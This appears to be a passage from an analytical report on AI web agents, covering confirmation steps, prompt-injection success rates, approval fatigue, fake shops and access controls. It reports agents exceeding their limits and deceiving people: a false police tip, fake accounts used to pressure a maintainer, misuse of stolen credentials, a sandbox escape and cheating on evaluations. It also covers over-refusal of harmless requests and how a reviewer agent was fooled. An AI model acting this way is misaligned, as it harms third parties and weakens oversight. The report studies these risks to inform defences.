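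The results were much better for the actions that matter most. ChatGPT Agent asked every time before completing a financial transaction or changing who could open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message, though the card doesn't give the number of cases. ChatGPT Agent was less consistent about refusing, turning down 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for the newer version of Operator.

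All these percentages count only the occasions when the agent should have asked, so they don't measure how often it asks unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be impractical to use. The percentages also come from tests of accidental errors, so they don't show whether an agent would still ask after a malicious page had misled it.

OpenAI has described improvement in its newest models in more general terms, writing in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model is "significantly less likely" to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. This is encouraging, but a model that avoids destructive actions may still fail to ask a person before taking a legitimate, consequential one.

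### How often prompt injection succeeds

The most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble the persuasion fraudsters use on people, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). A filter that looks for suspicious commands may therefore miss a page that claims to need the user's details for an urgent security check.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, tested five open-source agents, including Browser Use, Skyvern and Agent-E, against this kind of deception. All five ran on GPT-4o with default settings. The test pages combined five kinds of persuasion, such as urgency or the promise of a reward, with four harmful aims, such as obtaining private data or getting the agent to download a file. The researchers also varied whether the page contradicted what the agent already knew, and how far the harmful action departed from the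 user's request. Combining these variations across five everyday situations, including shopping and job applications, produced 500 tasks.

VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card on repeated attacks against an agent that operates a whole computer through its screen, not just a browser.

| Agent and date | Attack setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions | 62% without safeguards, 23% with the final model |
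| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Stray or malicious instructions in its visual browser | 5% |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Attempts to extract private data from the conversation | 22% |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Attempts to make the agent fetch private data and pass it on | 33% |
| Five open-source agents, January 2026 | 500 tasks on deceptive pages | 67.5% on average |
| Anthropic's computer-use agent, February 2026 | One attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
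| Anthropic's computer-use agent, February 2026 | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |

Readers can't use the table to rank the agents. OpenAI built the Operator test from attacks that had already worked, so the 62% figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary page would fool an agent. The test was also small, with only 31 scenarios. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate for the final model could have been from about 11% to 40%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining successful attacks by hand and considered only one truly concerning, and the monitor caught that one.

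ChatGPT Agent's figures are for the model without its monitors and confirmation steps, so the complete product should do better. A newer agent isn't always safer, since ChatGPT Agent did slightly worse than the preceding version of Operator on both tests of private data.

Anthropic's figures are the most worrying, because they show what persistence can achieve. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance that at least one of 200 would succeed is

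1 − 0.822²⁰⁰ ≈ 1

so the attacker would be practically certain to get through. The actual rate was 78.6%, which means that the agent resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried. Still, the safeguards only reduced the rate to 57.1%. On a public page that many agents visit, an attacker can afford to keep trying.

An attack counts as successful in these tests if the agent did what the attacker wanted, whether or not a user would have lost anything. A confirmation step might still stop a purchase, because there is an obvious point to ask the user, just before paying. It is less likely to stop an agent from revealing a home address while filling in what looks like an ordinary form.

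Wu and colleagues also built a defensive program that runs before the agent takes a risky action. It checks whether the page contradicts information the agent already has, and whether the action goes beyond what the user asked for. A page that offers a survey and then requests a bank card number would fail the second check. The program reduced successful attacks by up to 78.1% on average and made the agents 7.7% slower. If that reduction applied to the overall average success rate, about 15% of attacks would still succeed.

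GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably resist these pages better. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked when placed directly in the chat, but worked more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. This weakness matters for web agents because they read outside content at every step. OpenAI has called prompt injection an open challenge for agent security.

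### Users who approve without reading

A confirmation step depends on the user as much as on the agent. As a rough guide,

share of mistakes prevented = share of risky actions where the agent asks × share of mistakes the user notices when asked

OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by approximately 90%. If Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of cases, users would have had to notice about 98% of the mistakes put before them to achieve that, which seems optimistic. A user who noticed half would prevent 46% of all mistakes. Asking every time would raise this to 50%, so there is more to gain from requests that people actually read.

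The best evidence on how people respond to frequent permission requests comes from coding agents. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how users reacted when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often had to stop for permission. Some users, tired or lacking expertise, approved commands they didn't fully understand. Others switched to a mode with no enforced limits. A sizable minority wrote rules that approved a very broad class of commands in advance.

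In these cases, users whose agent asked too often abandoned the checks but kept using the agent. This is worse for safety than abandoning the agent, which is the outcome people often warn about.

OpenAI had a second agent review the coding agent's requests for approval, which would otherwise have interrupted the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within limits that needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, so it asked the user only three times.

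People stop reading the requests because it is hard to keep reading carefully when doing so rarely changes the answer. If the reviewer's decisions were right, a user who approved all 720 requests without reading them would have been wrong about seven, or 1%.

Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for using a separate reviewer, which is that the main agent is trying to complete the task and may treat the need for approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead, but it still makes mistakes. In tests on artificial cases, it stopped 90.3% of actions in which the agent had overstepped on its own initiative. It stopped 99.3% of three serious kinds of prompt injection, but only 90.2% when the test included every kind. OpenAI considers most of the additional misses minor. Its testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues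 warn against treating it as a guarantee.

Shopping should cause less approval fatigue than coding, because an order needs one approval instead of hundreds. Someone buying a television will probably read the request, but someone whose agent reorders groceries every week may stop reading after a month. Spending limits are then more useful than more approval requests. A good request would give the product, the total, the shop and the delivery address, and leave out steps that the user can easily undo.

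### How many tasks fail because of caution?

Caution clearly led early agents to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI tuned Operator to be especially careful, and on a standard test of chat requests it responded properly to only 55% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. Users who met those refusals would reasonably have concluded that Operator was not very useful.

Caution is a less plausible explanation for the low scores on more recent tests. In ClawBench, caution can explain at most about a quarter of the failed runs the researchers examined.

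A benchmark can also exaggerate the drawbacks of asking for approval. An agent that stops to ask fails the task if nobody is there to answer. In ordinary use, the user answers and the order goes through a minute later. The delay is a problem only when the user is asleep or the last ticket sells in the meantime, and in those cases advance permission with a price limit is a better solution than an agent that never asks.

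### Fake shops

Confirmation steps handle fake online shops badly, a danger several news outlets reported in November 2026. Scammers are using AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and shopping agents often can't tell the difference, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026). Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that the data company Spokeo had found 65 fake shops imitating 60 brands by 15 November.

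Much of the evidence concerns chatbots that recommend shops, not agents that buy from them. Podqi, a firm that looks for infringements of its clients' brands, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. It checked 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it.

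According to Podqi figures reported by Focal News, more than 18% of answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. That is above the rate for even the worst chatbot in Landymore's account, so the two figures must measure different things. The higher figure may include dead links and other harmless errors. Podqi also benefits from public concern about fake shops. Its questions about regional websites seemed especially likely to bring up such shops, so ordinary shoppers may encounter fewer of them.

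Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports a test closer to real shopping. Nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 shopping runs, though Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time. This gap suggests that developers can train models to avoid at least obvious fakes.

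Asking the user to approve an order may not prevent a purchase from a fake shop, because everything else in the request can look right. In one of Podqi's examples, Perplexity sent shoppers to a fake Stussy shop, calling it the clothing brand's official website and "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items". A user who had read that would probably approve the order.

Handing control to the user could make things worse, because the user would type their own card number into the fake shop. A substitute card number would protect the real card, but not the money spent on that order.

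Spokeo advises shoppers to look for misspelled web addresses, missing contact details, prices that seem too good to be true and warnings on sites that track scams. Software could check several of these before the agent asks for approval, and would do so more reliably than a person glancing at a phone.

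## Do access controls restrain an agent that acts without permission?

Access controls can slow but don't reliably stop an agent that acts against its developer's wishes, and its attempts don't always alert anyone. Checks on legal identity are probably the hardest for it to pass. In two safety-test incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used a real company's credentials without permission and created fake accounts to pressure a stranger.

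### The argument for access controls as a safeguard

An agent that tries to keep itself running on computers its developer doesn't control has to rent a server, so it needs money and a way to pay. The server company may ask for an email address, a phone number and a card, and perhaps proof of identity. The agent has no passport or bank account. Any of these checks might stop it, and each leaves a record, such as a card number or a network address, that investigators can follow.

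Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who want agents to take part in markets, regard these checks as obstacles to remove. But the checks are useful to anyone worried about unauthorised agents. Letting agents open accounts by themselves would also help unauthorised agents, unless every such account could be traced to a person or company accountable for it.

The argument depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail. The agent must need something from outside services that it doesn't already have, and it must be unable to find anyone who will lend it a name, a phone or a card, either willingly or because they were fooled. The services must actually carry out their checks, and somebody must notice suspicious attempts in time to act.

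### Many checks, but also many services

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the choice of services. If renting a server involves five checks and the agent has an even chance of passing each, its chance of passing all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. That looks reassuring, but the agent can try another company. If it tries 100 companies and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%.

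In practice, an agent's attempts are correlated, because an agent with no legal identity will fail at every company that requires one. Its success therefore depends on the least strict company that sells what it needs. Strict checks at the ten largest providers do little to stop it if an eleventh requires only an email address and a prepaid balance.

Repeated attempts also give people more chances to notice the agent. If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of getting the agent found and shut down, an agent that keeps trying will be caught before it succeeds about 38% of the time. If the chance is 10%, that figure rises to 76%, even though the checks are no harder to pass. Companies could therefore add a good deal of protection by reporting suspicious sign-ups, without making things harder for ordinary customers.

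### Tests from 2023

The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023. It describes a test in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

The testers helped GPT-4 a great deal, including by operating the browser for it, though people often tell the story as if the model had planned and carried out the whole scheme. The test is good evidence that GPT-4 could write a convincing lie, but not that it could have run such an errand alone.

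The testers belonged to a group that later became METR, an independent organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. Later in 2023 the group gave 12 tasks to agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, choosing the kind of tasks an independent agent might need to perform. The agents completed only the easiest. At that time, lack of skill was probably a bigger obstacle to an unauthorised agent than any login or identity check. Agents are now far more capable, so the checks matter more.

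### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites. The models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or special access, and got around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

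Most of these cases are examples of what Anthropic calls "persistence". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". GLM-5's repeated attempts at Zillow's bot check were a milder example. When an agent tries to get around a restriction, the restriction protects the site only if it is technically strong enough to stop the agent.

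The models were working on tasks that people had given them, so none of this shows that Claude wanted money or computing power for itself. The report is better evidence about the other half of the argument, how an agent responds when a site or its own tools block it.

Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact. It doesn't name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, so outsiders can't easily check that claim. Anthropic also learned of the cases late. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that they came to light in a review that began in July, and takes this as a sign that the company knew too little about what its models were doing at the time.

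Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This is a stronger measure than telling the model how to behave, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But Anthropic can't measure how well an agent handles live websites while the agent is offline. The suspension covers only internal evaluations, and customers' agents still use the live web.

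Even an isolated test environment can fail to contain an agent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from one and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### A false tip to the police

The case that drew the most attention began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. Anthropic noted that the site gave no description of a perpetrator.

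Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They covered the steps that access controls usually guard, but they didn't rule out submitting forms, which the site also allowed. So this model didn't break an explicit rule by submitting a false murder tip, though the tip could count as destructive.

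The police could have prevented the submission by requiring a login, but a witness who is afraid of a suspect may not come forward under their own name. Some services have good reasons to check little before accepting a submission, so they have to sort true submissions from false ones afterwards. That worked in this case, where the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

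But the filter didn't alert anyone to the agent. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nobody checks who sent the thousands of messages a spam filter discards, so an agent can fail such a check repeatedly without being noticed. In the invented example above, the chance that a failed attempt leads to an investigation would be close to zero.

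Fortune also mentions a second government website, where an Anthropic model submitted forms although it had been instructed to stop just before submitting them. In this case the model did have a limit, but no software enforced it. Blocking the final request, as ClawBench's interceptor does, would have been safer.

### Putting pressure on a person

An agent that can't pass a check can try to persuade someone else to help. The clearest recent case comes from cybersecurity exercises that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran from 25 to 28 July 2026. Agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go into software that other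 people install, into accepting it.

The maintainer served as a human access control, which Mythos 5 tried to get past by deception. In a statement quoted by KRDO, AISI said it had not previously seen unprompted deception "of this severity" aimed at a real person. In the 2023 test, by contrast, GPT-4 had help from testers and needed one small favour.

The attempt failed, as did the others in these tests, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). That is some evidence in favour of having a person approve changes, but one maintainer's decision is little evidence that most people would resist, such as a busy employee who receives a plausible request. Creating several accounts was also no great obstacle for the agent, so a website that counts each account as a different person can count one agent as many people.

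AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents open internet access and having some safety filters switched off. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, AISI also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they mustn't do on the internet. These are good reasons not to expect the same behaviour from a shopping agent, but they only partly excuse the model, because an agent shouldn't need a specific rule against inventing people to pressure a stranger.

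A willing helper is harder to guard against than a deceived one. Someone who believes in an agent's cause, or whom the agent pays, can open a bank account in their own name and pass every identity check. The checks can't keep the agent out then, but investigators can use them to identify the helper, and the prospect of being questioned may deter some helpers.

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino list perfect copying among the ways agents differ from people. If a server account has no limit on how many programs may use it, one helper's identity could also support many copies of an agent. Limits on each customer's spending and computing power would reduce this risk, as would a second check when a small new account suddenly requests a thousand processors.

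### Credentials that belong to someone else

An agent may not need its own account if it can use a person's, because a login checks only whether the visitor has the right credentials.

In another of the July incidents, Mythos 5 published software on PyPI, a public library of programs, and a security company ran it, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The model obtained credentials from the company and used them to enter more of its systems. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the software, but evidently too late to protect that company. With the credentials, the model no longer had to pass as a new customer, so an identity check at sign-up would have made no difference.

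The model had considered whether it was on the real internet, and had written that if it was, publishing the software would be a real attack. It decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026. To test whether the behaviour depended on that belief, Anthropic altered a record of the incident to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

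Anthropic also points out that in these incidents the models pursued nothing beyond the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide the evidence. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The distinction is fair because an agent that breaks into a company after misunderstanding an exercise is easier to correct than one that tries to escape its developer, though the difference may matter little to the company whose credentials it used.

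Delegated credentials would reduce the damage in such cases, because an agent that took one would get only the permissions its owner had granted.

### Services with weak checks

Some services have faulty checks on their users. In a test by the security firm Aikido, Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in an imitation gym's software and exploited it in nine of ten attempts, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. The test used one agent and one invented service, without the model's extended reasoning. Aikido's researchers thought the model would have refused more often with extended reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 exploits flaws in general.

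The appearance of a website is a poor guide to its security. A site may hide a button from people who aren't allowed to press it but never check whether a request came from someone with permission. Most human visitors will never notice, but an agent that examines how the site works may notice within minutes. Companies should therefore make the server check every sensitive request.

Anthropic had already warned in its February system card for Opus 4.6 that the model could be "overly agentic" when coding or using a computer, taking risky actions without first asking permission.

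### How often does this happen?

The published rates vary enormously because the conditions do.

| Test or review | Conditions | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of past evaluations | Runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | 3 incidents in 141,006 runs |
| Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview | Automated search for attempts to get around restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions |
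| AISI's tests, all models | Hacking exercises with open internet and some safeguards off | 10 of 122 runs |
| AISI's tests, Mythos 5 only | The same | 9 of 43 runs |
| Aikido's test of Opus 4.6 | One imitation service with a flaw | 9 of 10 attempts |

AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem isn't limited to one developer. AISI's overall figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, and those for Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The figures for Mythos Preview come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on that model's system card, and the review's figures come from Fortune.

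The review's rate was about one incident in 47,000 runs, while Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five at AISI. Most of the runs in the review probably gave Claude little reason or opportunity to misbehave, whereas AISI's exercises asked the agents to hack something and left internet access open. The low rate is a better guide to the average run, and the high rate to what happens when a model with a difficult goal has few restraints.

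A low rate can still produce many incidents. A completion is a single response from a model, and an agent may produce dozens during one task. If 0.01% of completions involved an attempt to get around a restriction, a million completions would include 100 such attempts. The actual rate for Mythos Preview was lower, but popular agents produce far more than a million completions.

### Agents that are already inside

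Logins and payment checks on the public web don't restrain an agent that already has the access it needs. An AI company's own agents may work on its servers with credentials from its staff. Such an agent wouldn't have to rent a server or pass an identity check to run a copy of itself there.

METR studied this danger in February and March 2026 with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of METR's findings, agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without their company's permission. This doesn't mean that METR caught an agent starting one.

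The supposed motive is fairly ordinary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to pursue a solution aggressively, or at least to convince the people grading them that they have found one. More computing power could help with almost any hard task. METR wrote that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Cheating on a test is very different from setting up a secret copy, but in both cases the agent puts the result ahead of the rules.

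The relevant controls for these agents are the company's own. The company can give each agent only the credentials its task requires, limit its computing power, and have someone review unexplained programs. A bank's identity check matters only if the agent later needs something from outside the company.

### Should an agent fail the task instead?

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft should guide Microsoft's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

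Under this rule, Mythos 5 would have reported that it couldn't find the protected data, and GLM-5 would have told its user that Zillow had blocked it. Anthropic already has a narrower rule that prohibits Claude in Chrome from bypassing CAPTCHAs.

An agent that gives up at every obstacle is useless. If a page fails to load, the user wants it to try again, and if a menu doesn't respond, it should look for another way to choose the same option. But it should stop at a prohibition, so it has to tell a prohibition from a malfunction. This is often difficult because a blocked page and a broken one can look alike. When the agent can't tell, it should ask the user, because a wrong guess may harm someone else far more than a minute's delay inconveniences the user.

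A bigger problem is that training and testing often reward agents for carrying on. ClawBench fails an agent that stops at a CAPTCHA, and developers compete on such scores. A model that has learned from thousands of tasks that only completion earns a reward may not stop just because a written rule requires it. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training when it published the document. For the rule to work, developers will have to train agents on some tasks they can't properly complete, and reward them for saying so. Anthropic is changing its own training to make further misbehaviour less likely, but according to Сизов it also says that alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developer intends, isn't yet sufficient for web search and computer use.

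If developers succeed in getting agents to respect access controls, even weak controls will become more useful. A notice forbidding agents would stop an agent that follows this rule, even though the notice can't technically block it. An agent already defying its developer would ignore the notice, and only a check it couldn't pass would stop it.
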